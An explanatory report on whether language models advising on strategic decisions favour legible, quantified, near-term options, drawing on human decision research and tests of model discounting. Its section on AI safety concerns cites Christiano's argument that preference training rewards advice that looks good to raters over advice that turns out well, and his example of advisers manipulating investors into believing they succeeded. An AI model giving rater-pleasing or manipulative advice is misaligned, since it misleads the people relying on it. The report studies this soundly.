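# Legibility bias when AI systems advise on strategic decisions

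## What legibility bias means and how it could be shown

People now ask large language models for advice on strategic decisions, such as which product to fund, which research programme to back, or which risk to deal with first. Legibility bias is a suspected fault in that advice. A model has the bias if it favours an option more than the option's expected value warrants because the payoff is easy to state and check. (Expected value is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability.) Researchers have tested parts of this hypothesis on models and on people, but no study appears to have followed advice from the wording of an option, through the model's recommendation, to a person's decision.

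In this report, a legible option is one whose payoff someone can state as a number, with a date and supporting evidence. An example is a cost-cutting programme that has already worked at two sites. A speculative option, such as basic research with no product in view, has a payoff that may be large but is distant, hard to measure or of unknown probability. Many real proposals fall between the two.

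When someone asks a model to choose between options, it receives their description as a string of tokens (words and fragments of words), assigns a probability to each possible next token, picks one, and repeats. Unless it writes out a calculation or calls a separate tool, it does not work through figures as a spreadsheet would. Developers shape the probabilities by training the model to predict huge amounts of text, and later by preference training, which adjusts it towards the answers that human or automated raters prefer. The wording of the options can therefore matter a great deal, and the same question can draw different answers on different runs. The model will usually add a narrative explanation, a written rationale for its recommendation, but this text comes from the same process and may not describe what actually caused the choice. Anyone testing for bias therefore has to count choices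 over many runs and treat the stated reasons with some suspicion.

### Where the word comes from

The political scientist James C. Scott gave "legible" its present sense in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a book about why large government schemes fail. The blog essay *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) quotes his early description of states trying "to make a society legible", arranging the population so that officials could more easily tax it, conscript it and prevent rebellion.

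Scott's later summary, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), published in the online journal Cato Unbound, begins with a road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road because it goes to Guilford, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. These names work well for locals but badly for an ambulance dispatcher, since several nearby towns have their own Durham Road. The state calls it Route 77, which is better for a stranger but leaves out where the road goes.

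Forestry is the case that bears most on advice. Officials in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony wanted to know what revenue a forest would yield, so they sorted trees into five size classes, estimated the timber in each, and worked out a sustainable annual cut. Their account left out fodder, thatch, fruit, medicinal bark and nearly all the wildlife. Foresters then replanted the woods to suit the account, in straight rows of a single species and a single age. For nearly a century this produced steady yields at low cost, and the measured option looked like the right one. Then the soil that the old forest had built up became depleted, and growth fell steeply. Scott offers the story as a cautionary tale, without estimating how often simplification goes wrong. The economist Donald Boudreaux, replying in the same issue of Cato Unbound, stressed the gains from standard, widely readable information,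 which lets people who have never met do business and exchange ideas.

Scott applied the word "legible" to land and people, and the blogger Elizabeth extended it to claims and arguments in *Epistemic Legibility* (2022). She calls a claim legible if a reader can easily check it, whether or not it is true. Her example is a figure for English GDP in 1700, with a method and a reference, that she produced by banging on the keyboard. It is very legible and almost certainly wrong. The vague claim "Historically, England was rich" is much harder to engage with. Someone can show what is wrong with a legible claim, while the accuracy of a vague one remains unknown. This is a good reason to give legible options some credit, and any charge of bias has to allow for it.

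Jan Kulveit pushed back a few months later in *Limits to Legibility* (2022), using the example of AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go. Part of its reasoning is a search through possible moves, which a person can follow step by step. The more important part is a neural network's estimate of how promising a position is, which rests on a vast number of past games and is hard to explain. Kulveit thinks expert judgement is often similar, and that if people demand explicit reasons for it, they get reasons made up after the fact. Someone then refutes those weak reasons and rejects the good judgement along with them. A Go grandmaster who played only the moves that were easiest to justify would play much worse. Kulveit still thinks society would gain from somewhat more transparent reasoning, and suggests that experts who cannot explain a judgement should at least describe the experience behind it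 and how often similar judgements have proved right.

### Three claims under one name

The hypothesis bundles together three claims that need separate evidence.

- **A tilt to quantified payoffs.** The model gives extra weight to whatever the description expresses as a number.
- **A tilt to near payoffs.** The model marks down delayed payoffs by more than the discount rate justifies. The discount rate is the rate at which a payoff loses value per unit of delay.
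- **A tilt to well-evidenced payoffs.** The model marks down an option with thin evidence by more than the thinness of the evidence lowers its expected value.

In ordinary business cases these three occur together, because a payoff due next year is usually easier to estimate than one due in a decade, and more likely to have a track record. A model that recommends cost-cutting over basic research could therefore be showing any of the three, or none. They can also occur separately. A model might have no preference for early payoffs and still favour options that come with figures. Favouring figures need not lead to the cautious choice either, because the most prominent number in a start-up's pitch is often the size of a market that does not yet exist.

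### A worked example

Suppose a company can afford one of two projects. Each costs $10M now, and the company's discount rate is 8% a year. Option A returns $14M in one year with probability 90%. Option B returns $200M in six years with probability p. Either project returns nothing if it fails. In millions of dollars, the net values are:

A: (0.9 × 14) / 1.08 − 10 ≈ 1.7

B: (p × 200) / 1.08⁶ − 10 ≈ 126p − 10

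B has a higher expected value than A once p exceeds about 9.3%. If the company knows that p is 15%, B is worth about $8.9M, and an adviser who recommends A has made a mistake, at least if the client wants the highest expected value. For the same client, recommending B would be a mistake if p were 5%.

Now suppose the evidence only places p somewhere between 3% and 20%, so B could be worth anything from −$6.2M to $15.2M. Treating every value in the range as equally likely gives an average p of 11.5% and makes B worth $4.5M, well above A. Another approach is to treat equal ratios as equally likely, so that p is as likely to lie between 3% and 6% as between 6% and 12%. The average is then about 9.0%, and B is worth $1.3M, less than A. Both readings of the evidence are defensible, so choosing A is not in itself biased, even though A is the legible option in every respect. A company that could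 not survive losing $10M would have a further reason to choose A, which expected value in dollars leaves out.

The break-even probability also depends on the discount rate, r. It equals 0.063 × (1 + r)⁵, which is 7.7% at a rate of 4% and 12.7% at a rate of 15%. Suppose a model is told that p is 11% and the rate is 8%, and still picks A. It is behaving as if the rate were at least 11.8%, or as if p were below 9.3%. An observer cannot tell from a single choice whether the model is tilted against delay or against uncertain evidence.

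### What would count as proof

A preference for A does not by itself show legibility bias. A test has to either change something that should not affect the choice or establish the right answer in advance.

The format swap test does the former by changing which attribute appears as a number while keeping the information the same. It is modelled on experiments with people by Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), reported in *Does counting change what counts?* In one of them, participants chose between a cheaper hotel and a better-rated one. Half saw the prices as figures and the ratings as rows of stars, while the other half saw the ratings as figures and the prices as rows of cash symbols. Everyone knew that prices ran from $100 to $500 and ratings from 1 to 5, so a row of symbols could stand for a definite amount. Both groups saw the same hotels, so any difference between their choices has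 to come from the format. Across the experiments, people moved towards whichever option was better on the numeric attribute, a tendency the researchers call quantification fixation.

Chang and colleagues added two checks that a test of models should copy. First, they ran versions with both attributes in words and versions with both in numbers, as a baseline for the mixed versions. Second, they tested whether people took the number as a hint about importance, since people presumably measure what they care about. People did not do so in the restaurant scenario, where about as many rated cost the more important attribute when the figures described cost as when they described travel time. A test of language models would need to rule out this explanation again, because a reader who sensibly infers importance from what was measured is not biased.

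With p fixed at 12%, testing the example takes two versions of the same prompt. One gives the probabilities as figures and the payoffs as grades on a scale, with a key that gives the value of each grade. The other gives the payoffs as figures and the probabilities as grades. A model that responded only to the content would choose A equally often in both. A model biased toward numbers would choose A more often in the first version, where the figures are "90%" and "12%", and B, the speculative option, more often in the second, where they are "$14M" and "$200M".

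The format swap test shows that wording changes the model's choice, but not which wording produces the better choice. To test that, a researcher needs a known benchmark. With the 8% rate and the payoffs stated in full, the researcher can raise p in steps from 5% to 20% and note where the model switches from A to B. The correct switching point is 9.3%. A model that switched at 15% would choose A, worth $1.7M, until B's expected value reached about $8.9M. Consistently late switching across different cases and phrasings would be bias, whereas errors scattered on both sides of 9.3% would be noise.

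Small changes to B can then separate the other two tilts. A payoff of $200M in six years has the same present value, at 8%, as $136M in one year. If the model picks B more often after that substitution, it is penalising delay by more than the stated rate. To test for a tilt to good evidence, one can keep p at 12% and change only its source, for example from the record of several hundred similar projects to the opinion of a small panel. This test is the hardest to interpret because a careful adviser might reasonably suspect the panel of optimism and lower its estimate, so the prompt has to say that the 12% already allows for that. If the model still penalised B, that would look like ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown odds when there is no reason to think the unknown odds are worse.

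A model may pass a benchmark test by recognising a textbook exercise and doing the arithmetic, yet still lean towards the legible option in a long, messy strategy memo that doesn't state p. Real strategic choices seldom have a known correct answer, so the format swap test, which doesn't need one, is more useful for them.

Even a clear tilt toward legible options in a model's advice may not affect human decisions, since some people ignore advice and others have already settled on the same option. To test for an effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive the model's advice or not, give both groups the same options, and compare their choices. The group without advice is essential because people also tend to favor numbers without a model's help. If 70% of them choose the legible option unaided and 70% choose it after reading the advice, the advice has had no overall effect,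 even if the model is biased. Because good advice changes decisions too, a difference between the groups would not be enough to establish bias. The full claim requires evidence both that the recommendations are tilted and that this tilt shifts decisions.

### Why people in AI safety worry about it

Much of the concern goes back to *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano contrasts persuading someone to vote for a candidate with helping them work out whether they should. Trial and error can improve persuasion, because it is easy to try many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't improve the help in the same way, because no quick measurement shows whether electing the candidate helped to create the kind of society the voter wants. He draws the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime. Machine learning is trial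 and error on an enormous scale, so he expects it to widen the existing gap between what institutions can measure and what people care about. For a time, people would notice the failures and fix the measures. Eventually the systems would become too complicated for that, and society would drift towards whatever was easy to measure. In one of his examples, investors who try to do good with their money end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

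Christiano was writing about what AI systems optimise, but his argument would extend to advice between two options through preference training. Raters can judge right away whether a recommendation reads well, while the result of a six-year project arrives long after training has finished. Training therefore rewards advice that looks good to raters, whether or not it would turn out well. The model will learn to favour options that come with figures and citations if these impress raters, and the reverse if raters prefer bold visions. Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect some gap between advice that looks good and advice that is good, but little indication of its direction. Carl Shulman disputed his larger forecast in a comment on the essay; he thought that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to undo much of this kind of damage.

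Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, applies the word "legible" to the risks themselves in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to follow or in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to release a system while a problem they understand remains open, but they may well release it with an illegible problem unsolved because they do not see the problem. Dai concludes that solving a legible problem can do harm, since it removes a reason to wait and leaves less time for the problems that nobody in charge has noticed. Dai also considers making an illegible problem legible almost as good as solving it.

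Some commenters on Dai's post doubted that leaders would stop even for problems they understood. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself MechaHitler. The same commenter also suggested that legibility might track importance fairly well, and that many obscure problems might be neglected for good reason. This second objection matters more here, because if it is correct, an adviser who favours legible problems is mostly right to do so. Dai offers no measurement that would settle the matter, and declined to include examples in the original post, saying that readers would dismiss them as not being real problems.

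Another commenter observed that legibility is "a two-place word", because a problem is legible to somebody. Safety researchers may easily understand a problem that voters or ministers don't. The same is true of options. For example, a drug company's chemists may understand a research proposal that its finance department can't follow. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about both chemistry and finance, so the options legible to it may differ from those legible to the person it advises.

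In a follow-up post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), Dai listed some of these illegible problems, including the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good. Dai felt somewhat hopeless about ever explaining them all to the people who matter, but found some hope in the possibility that future AI advisers might understand them. An adviser with legibility bias would be poorly suited to this role, because it would rank such problems low for much the same reasons that busy officials do. Many of the problems are philosophical, so Dai's hope depends on AI systems becoming competent at philosophy. Dai regards achieving that competence as another problem that is still largely illegible and therefore neglected.

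## How numbers and older decision aids shape human choices

The baseline for measuring any effect of AI is how officials and company boards choose between legible and speculative options without a language model. If they already favour the legible options, even a model that favours neither kind might push them towards bolder choices. The evidence on that baseline comes from psychology, management research, and tests of the planning software that preceded language models.

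### What a number does to a choice

The fullest evidence comes from Chang and colleagues, whose hotel experiment was the model for the format swap test. They ran 21 experiments with just over 23,000 people and preregistered their predictions and planned analysis before running them. Twenty of the experiments showed quantification fixation, and the other tested a rival explanation. In the hotel experiment, 51.6% of participants chose the more expensive, better-rated hotel when the ratings were given as numbers, and 33.0% chose it when the prices were given as numbers instead.

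The table compares that result with six others. Each row covers one of the two options and shows how many people chose it when the number described its strong point and when the number described its weak point.

| Choice | Option followed | Number on strong point | Number on weak point | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Better rated, dearer | 51.6% | 33.0% | 18.6 |
| Summer intern | Better management grade | 83.8% | 68.9% | 14.9 |
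| Conference site | Better connected | 78.0% | 60.8% | 17.2 |
| Promotion | Likelier to advance | 44.2% | 21.8% | 22.4 |
| Hiring for real pay | Better maths score | 66.5% | 54.5% | 12.0 |
| Charity gift, in person | Better finance score | 56.7% | 41.4% | 15.3 |
| Charity gift, US national sample | Better finance score | 56.0% | 25.9% | 30.1 |

These shifts are large for a change that adds no information. In the hotel choice and both charity choices, changing the format alone changed which option the majority chose. The effect also appeared with several kinds of display. In place of a number, the hotel choice used a row of symbols, the intern choice a letter grade, the conference site choice a verbal description, and the charity choices a partly filled bar.

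The promotion experiment is the most useful for judging advice because it had baselines in which both probabilities were in the same format. Participants imagined choosing which of two software engineers to promote. One was more likely to advance through the ranks (95% against 80%), and the other was more likely to stay with the company (90% against 70%). When a probability appeared in words, participants also had a key to its numerical value, such as 95% for "almost certain". When both probabilities were in words, 32.7% of participants chose the engineer more likely to advance, compared with 27.9% when both were in numbers, a difference small enough to be chance. The share rose to 44.2% when only the probability of advancement was a number, and fell to 21.8% when only the probability of retention was.

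People's choices shifted when only one of the two attributes had a number, not whenever numbers were present. Typical strategy memos have this imbalance, giving savings in figures and research prospects in prose. People were also more willing to back an engineer's prospects when those prospects had a number attached, so quantification fixation could favour a speculative project whose champion supplied the figures.

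In most of these choices nobody can say which option was better, but the hiring experiment is an exception. Participants hired a real online worker and earned five cents for every trivia question that worker answered correctly. They chose between candidates using earlier scores in a maths game and a game about angles, and the maths score was the better guide to trivia performance. Participants who saw the maths scores as numbers earned 28 cents on average, while those who saw the angles scores as numbers earned 26 cents. Numbers helped when they described the more informative score and did some harm when they described the other, though the difference in average earnings was two cents.

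Chang and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to ease of comparison. People can see at once how much larger 75 is than 25, but they have to think about how far "good" is from "moderate". The researchers tested this with a choice between two proposals for a public park, one with a higher expected benefit to the community and the other more efficient. Some participants saw easy scores, 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw the same proportions as 51/68 and 23/92. With the easy scores, 84.1% chose the high-benefit park when benefit was given as a number, and 75.0% did when efficiency was. With the awkward fractions, the shares were 72.7% and 78.4%. The gap changed sign, so people may have leaned slightly away from numbers that were hard to use, though the researchers describe the result as a weakening of the effect.

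Results from the national charity sample are consistent with this. People who said they were comfortable with numbers showed more quantification fixation than people who were not, while measured mathematical skill made no detectable difference. If the same is true inside companies, the finance staff most comfortable with numbers could be among the most susceptible, and mathematical skill would not protect them.

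Several rival explanations had less support. The restaurant scenario tested whether people take a number as a hint about importance. When cost was the number, 72.4% rated it the more important attribute, against 76.4% when travel time was the number. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction from what that theory predicts. Chang and colleagues list the other explanations they tested in their paper's supplementary materials. Ambiguity aversion could not account for the results, since the effect persisted when a key told people exactly what each phrase meant. Precision did not seem to be the cause, because an estimated price of $25 to $45 had much the same effect as $35. People were not simply misjudging the size of the trade-off, since 77.6% perceived it correctly. The effect also persisted when people had to wait ten seconds before answering. People remembered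 numbers slightly better than symbols (93.3% against 91.7% correct), but this did not explain their choices. The researchers leave open whether people also trust numbers more, which could matter a good deal when the numbers come from an adviser.

It is harder to say how far these results apply to strategy. None of the choices in the main experiments depended on a payoff years away or on odds that nobody could state. Both attributes were known, and only their presentation differed. When a real proposal lacks a number, it is often because the people who wrote it don't know the answer, and a board can reasonably take that into account. The participants were mostly online workers and members of the public, who made one quick decision with little at stake. In *How Numbers Drive Behavioral Decision Making*, Katy Milkman, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that quantified information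 "really dominates" in trade-offs, but added that they were seeing this in a culture where numbers are everywhere.

### Options without a yardstick

In 1996, the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee proposed the evaluability hypothesis, which holds that people give an attribute little weight when they cannot tell whether a given value is good or bad. In his best-known example, one second-hand music dictionary has 10,000 entries and looks new, while another has 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both were willing to pay more for the larger one. People who saw only one were willing to pay more if it was the one that looked new, because they could tell that a torn cover was bad but did not know how many entries a music dictionary should have.

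Later work by Hsee and others named three things that make an attribute easier to evaluate: seeing the options side by side, knowing the range of possible values, and having an inborn sense of the scale, as people do for temperature. Chang and colleagues held all three constant and still found quantification fixation, so they propose ease of comparison as a fourth. They also showed people one hotel at a time and asked whether they would book it. When the rating was a number, 72.4% would book the expensive hotel, against 40.2% when the price was a number. For the cheap hotel, the format made no real difference. Putting options side by side may help people judge an unfamiliar attribute, but it doesn't stop them from giving more weight to the attribute shown as a number.

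A speculative project tends to be hard to evaluate in Hsee's sense. A manager can compare a 4% cost saving with last year's saving or a competitor's costs, but has little to compare with the chance of opening up a new class of materials. The evaluability hypothesis predicts that even a manager who doesn't dislike risk will give that chance too little weight.

Jennifer Mueller, Shimul Melwani and Jack Goncalo argued in *The Bias Against Creativity* (2012) that people are biased against novelty itself, at least when they feel uncertain. In one experiment, they created uncertainty by telling some participants that extra pay would depend on a lottery. Both groups said they valued creativity. But in a timed word-sorting test, which measures how readily people link ideas, the uncertain group linked creativity with bad things more readily than they linked practicality with bad things. In a second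 experiment, some participants wrote in support of the view that most problems have a single correct answer. They then rated an unusual running shoe as less creative than other participants did.

In *Innovating with Generative AI*, a review of how firms develop new products, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) treat this result as part of a wider pattern they call novelty-averse evaluation. They add that loss aversion makes the possible downside of a new idea more vivid than the upside, and that the mental load of judging many ideas makes people rely more on these habits. They describe the habits as low-effort rules of thumb that work well in stable conditions and fail in new ones. That is a stronger claim than two laboratory experiments can support by themselves, and it leaves open the possibility that aversion to novelty is often right. Most new ideas fail, so a person who marks down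 every unfamiliar proposal would be correct much of the time. An experimenter who doesn't know the true value of the running shoe cannot tell such a person from a biased one.

The order in which evaluators consider feasibility and novelty also seems to affect which ideas they choose. In 2026 work by Grumbach and others, cited by De Freitas and colleagues, evaluators who considered feasibility first chose ideas that were more innovative on average, but less varied, than those chosen by evaluators who considered novelty first. The more varied set may be better for a company that needs one outstanding success and can tolerate several failures. An adviser that always started with feasibility would therefore affect which ideas were chosen, even if each of its assessments was fair.

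### How organisations come to prefer the familiar

An organisation can come to favour legible options even when none of its members do. The organisation theorist James March gave the standard account in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). Exploitation means refining what an organisation already knows how to do, and exploration means searching and experimenting beyond it. The returns from exploration are less certain, take longer to arrive, and may go to a different department from the one that funded the search. An organisation that learns from results therefore gets quicker, clearer feedback about exploitation than about exploration. It does more exploitation and gets better at it, which makes exploitation look even better. March argued that this could serve an organisation well in the short run but destroy it in the long run.

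March warned that an organisation that only explores bears the cost of its experiments, gains little from them, and ends up with many half-developed ideas. A balance is difficult to find, and he offered no formula for it.

Clayton Christensen, Stephen Kaufman and Willy Shih laid part of the blame on financial tools in *Innovation Killers* (2008), an article in Harvard Business Review. They mainly criticized discounted cash flow analysis, the method used earlier to compare options A and B. It converts each future payment to a present value and adds up the results. They accepted the mathematics but objected to how companies use it, above all to the baseline. Analysts compare an investment with doing nothing, and commonly assume that a company that does nothing will keep earning what it earns today. But if competitors are investing, its profits will probably fall.

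The size of this error is easy to underestimate. Suppose a company earns $20M a year, and that spending $30M now on a new product would keep profits at that level for ten years. An analyst who assumes that the $20M will continue anyway sees no benefit, and values the project at −$30M. Now suppose that without the new product profits would fall by 10% a year, beginning with the first. At a discount rate of 8%, the value of the project in millions of dollars is the discounted sum of the profits it saves, less its cost:

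Σ 20 × (1 − 0.9ᵗ) / 1.08ᵗ − 30 ≈ 20, for t = 1 to 10

Changing the baseline moves the project from a loss of $30M to a gain of about $20M, with the same cost and discount rate. The false baseline is also more legible, because last year's profit is in the accounts, while the future decline has to be forecast.

The same example shows why a finance department might resist the correction. If profits would fall by only 5% a year, the project loses about $1.4M. The decision therefore depends on whether the decline is 5% or 10%, and the project's sponsor is likely to be the person most eager to supply that figure. A sponsor who could choose the baseline could justify nearly any project. A strict financial test limits the influence of a sponsor's enthusiasm, and it stops bad projects as well as good ones.

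An invented example shows when that defence holds. Suppose a company receives 100 speculative proposals costing $10M each, ten of which would succeed if funded. Its financial test screens out 80% of the failures but also 40% of the successes, so it rejects four good projects and passes six, along with 18 bad ones. If each success is worth $90M today, funding all 100 proposals would lose $100M, while funding the 24 that pass would gain $300M. If each success is worth more than $190M, however, the company would do better to fund everything. Whether a biased screen does harm therefore depends on how much the rare successes are worth, which is the quantity a company is least able to estimate.

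Experience may not settle the question because, as De Freitas and colleagues point out, screening inherently hides the mistake of rejecting a good project. A company that funds a bad project sees the loss in its accounts, but when it turns down a good one, the project usually never gets built and nobody finds out what it would have earned. Christensen and his co-authors argued from reasoning and business examples, so their article cannot show how often screening leads to the wrong decision.

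### What-if analysis and confidence

Since the spreadsheet, managers have had software that makes the consequences of a decision easier to see. In what-if analysis, a user builds a numerical model of a business, changes a decision or an assumption, and sees the predicted result. This was among the most widely used features of decision-support systems, the general name for software that helps managers choose. These systems are the nearest precedent for AI advice, and research on them showed early on that people can like an aid that does not help them.

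Davis, Kottemann and Remus (1991), in *What-if analysis and the illusion of control*, gave people a simulated production-scheduling task. What-if analysis improved the performance of about half of them and worsened that of the rest. All but one believed it had helped. Feedback showing that they had done worse with the tool did not correct that belief.

The same three researchers reported the best-known version of the finding in *Computer-Assisted Decision Making* (1994). Two of them, Davis and Kottemann, summarised it with other colleagues in *Overconfidence in What-if Analysis* (1996). According to that summary, people with what-if analysis made no better decisions in a production-scheduling task than people without it, but they thought the tool significantly more effective than working unaided. In related experiments, Davis and Kottemann offered people a simple but powerful decision rule.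 People rated the rule about as effective as what-if analysis, which is reminiscent of algorithm aversion. The researchers worried that users would stick with what-if analysis and neglect tools that might serve them better.

This overconfidence is usually called the illusion of control, a term from the psychologist Ellen Langer. She argued in 1975 that people who take an active part in a chance event expect too much of it, as though skill were involved. On this account, the typing caused the overconfidence, because people who enter ten scenarios by hand feel more in control of the outcome than people who don't.

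Two papers give reasons to doubt this explanation. Langer found that people who had chosen their own lottery ticket were reluctant to part with it. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that the tickets carried different football players, letters or symbols, so people may have liked the ones they picked. They may also have expected to feel worse about giving up a winning ticket if they had chosen it themselves. The economics experiment *Click’n’Roll* paid people according to their results and gave some of them control over the choice of lottery or over the moment that settled it. Neither kind of control changed what participants chose or how likely they thought they were to win.

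Davis and his co-authors had already suggested another possible cause in 1996. People who look at many simulated futures, a few of them successful, may find success easier to imagine and so judge it more likely. To separate the two causes, Davis's team proposed an experiment with four groups, in which people would either type in the scenarios or only read them, and would either see the predicted results or not. The paper reports no results from this experiment. If ease of imagining is the cause, what-if analysis would raise confidence most in plans that fit into a spreadsheet, because those are the only plans whose simulated success the user sees.

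Later and related studies have mixed results, and most use different tasks rather than repeating the 1994 experiment. In *The effect of decision support systems on managerial performance and decision confidence*, participants managed a company's liquid assets over 24 periods, and half of the participants used a what-if tool. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in performance or confidence. However, the best and worst performers with the tool were both more confident than their counterparts without it, so confidence was a poor guide to performance. Ben-Zvi (2012) studied 652 graduate students who built their own decision-support systems for a business simulation, and found that those who thought their system was effective tended to run more successful companies. This is a correlation, and the students may have thought well of their systems because their companies were succeeding.

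Some decision aids improved decisions. In *Decision Support System Effectiveness*, Sharda, Barr and McDonnell (1988) had teams of three play a business game for several weeks. The teams with decision support software made significantly better decisions. They also reported more confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant.

As with what-if analysis, perceived usefulness did not match results in a recent study of AI systems, though these systems did not give strategic advice. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), people made predictions with an AI system's help. Some could interact with the explanations of its predictions, and others could only read them. Compared with static explanations, interactive ones made people more likely to call the system useful in two of the three tasks, but did not improve their performance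 in any of them.

One study bears directly on how decision aids affect the balance between near and distant payoffs. In *The effect of planning horizon on the effectiveness of what-if analysis*, Kottemann and Remus (1992) gave one group a what-if model that looked one period ahead, another a model that covered several periods, and a third no model. Both groups with models beat the unaided group in the short run. In the long run, the unaided group beat both, which surprised the researchers, and the group with the longer model did better than the group with the shorter one. Displaying near-term results clearly may draw users towards them, though the experiment doesn't establish that this was the reason. The software gave no recommendations, so if it did shift people towards the short run, it did so only through what it let them see.

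The longer model did less damage, which suggests that the quality of an aid matters a great deal. The clearest evidence for this comes from marketing. *DSS Effectiveness in Marketing Resource Allocation Decisions* (Lilien et al., 2004) compared people who had a high-quality decision model with people who had only Excel as they allocated a sales force and decided which customers to target. Those with the model made objectively better decisions but did not necessarily rate their decisions, or the process behind them, any higher. This is the reverse of the what-if result, where people saw a benefit that wasn't there. Expert judges, standing in for top management, also found it hard to tell how good the decisions were. A study of AI advice that asked only users or their bosses whether the advice had helped could therefore overestimate or underestimate its benefit.

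## How language models weigh sooner against later payoffs

The bias toward sooner payoffs is the easiest part of the hypothesis to test by itself, because an experimenter can describe both payoffs as certain and vary only the amounts and dates. Economists and psychologists have run such tests on people for decades. They offer a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, and change the amounts until the person switches. Researchers have since put similar questions to language models. Some models appeared far less patient than people, others appeared far more patient, and many answered too inconsistently to be called either.

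### Measuring patience

At the switching point, the two rewards are worth the same to the chooser. The usual formula for human choices is hyperbolic:

V = x / (1 + kd)

Here V is the present value of a reward x that arrives after a delay d, and k is the discount parameter. A higher k means less patience. Suppose someone is indifferent between $100 now and $150 in twelve months. Then 100 = 150 / (1 + 12k), so k is 0.5 / 12, or about 0.042 per month.

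Companies normally use a fixed discount rate, which removes the same fraction of value every year. Over one year, a k of 0.042 per month has the same effect as a fixed rate of 50%. After ten years, the fixed rate leaves 1.7% of a payoff's value, while the hyperbolic formula leaves 16.7%. People who discount hyperbolically become more patient when both rewards move further away. The person in the example would pick $150 in two years over $100 in one year, because the formula values them today at $75 and $67. A company using the fixed 50% rate would remain indifferent.

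A researcher can fit a discount rate, k, to almost any set of answers, including those of a model that always picks the option listed first. For this reason, *EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests for AI agents, reports competence and reliability scores alongside its measure of patience.

### Early models

In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) offered OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens (a made-up currency) in one month and a larger number later. The extra delay ranged from one month to three years, the implied interest rate ranged from 5% to 200% a year, and the questions covered 22 languages. GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time, and its choices did not vary with the interest rate. GPT-4's choices did vary with the rate, but it chose the later reward only 16% of the time, which implied a discount rate of roughly 170% to 220%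 a year. When the questions were in English and used dollars, the implied discount rate was 119%, compared with 4% to 30% in similar studies of people.

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before choosing raised its share of later choices to 34.5%, but the model was still less patient than people. Without step-by-step reasoning, it chose the later reward 29% of the time when the question was in Malay and 5% of the time when it was in Russian.

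In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) gave nine models a choice between a smaller sum now and $1,000 after a delay of up to 50 years. They first checked whether each model valued a payoff less as the delay grew and preferred some money to none. Six models failed, and four of those, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2.1, sometimes chose $0 now over the later payoff. The three that passed, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all discounted later payoffs more steeply than people do. The hyperbolic formula fitted the two GPT-4 models almost perfectly but Gemini rather poorly, so its estimate of Gemini's discount rate, k, is less informative.

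These results suggest that models from 2023 and early 2024 tended to favor sooner payoffs. Developers have since replaced all of those models, and results for newer models differ.

### How far a prompt shifts the choice

An adviser should be more patient for some clients than for others. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether twelve models from six companies could adjust in this way. Each model saw a series of eight choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and named the question at which it would first choose to wait. The researchers used the answer to calculate a discount factor, the share of its value that a payoff keeps over the delay. They then repeated the task with instructions that either told the model to be future-oriented or present-oriented, or gave it a role,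 such as a man, a woman, an AI, a finance minister, a resident of Iran or a person living through a national disaster.

The task allowed discount factors from 0.62 to 0.95, so the future-oriented and present-oriented instructions could change a model's discount factor by at most 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini shifted by nearly that much. Both are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. GPT-4o discounted later payoffs more steeply when told to be future-oriented. Some models, including the larger grok-3, gave the same answer in every trial, while Llama 3.1 8B's answers varied widely.

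The two responsive models chose the later reward more readily in the role of a finance minister and less readily in a disaster scenario. They also leaned towards the later reward when told to act as an AI. No model's choices changed with the country in the prompt.

The experiment provides little evidence about discounting at the rates companies use. Turning 19 cents into 20 in four weeks is a return of about 95% a year with compounding, so a model would choose to wait whether it discounted at 8% or 90% a year. The amounts are also trivial, and people tend to discount small sums more steeply than large ones.

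General instructions to be rational may not help much either. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) told twelve older models to think of themselves as rational investors before answering standard questions about preferences and beliefs. The models' answers became only modestly more rational.

### Patient on a questionnaire, erratic beyond it

The most detailed work so far is *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026). The study began with a standard questionnaire of 27 choices, such as $31 now or $85 in a week. The answers give a discount rate, k, which is higher when delayed payoffs lose value faster. Two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, had rates of 0.0025 and 0.0016 per day. A Claude model and a Gemini model each scored 0.0016. The benchmark for people was 0.013,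 which is five to eight times as high. At that rate, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 today, while at the models' rates it is worth $93 to $95.

Being more patient than people is a low bar for a business adviser. With a k of 0.0016 per day, a chooser would want about $158 in a year to give up $100 now. A company with a discount rate of 8% would accept $108. (A year is longer than any delay in the questionnaire, so the $158 is an extrapolation.)

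The researchers then searched for the exact point where the Qwen models switched, keeping the immediate sum fixed and raising the later one to as much as 20 times its size. Qwen3-4B switched on 26 of the 27 questions, but its median k was 0.018, about seven times its questionnaire score and above the human benchmark. Qwen3-8B switched on only eight questions. One explanation is that the models had learned the usual answers to a well-known questionnaire but had no stable preference, though the experiment does not show this directly.

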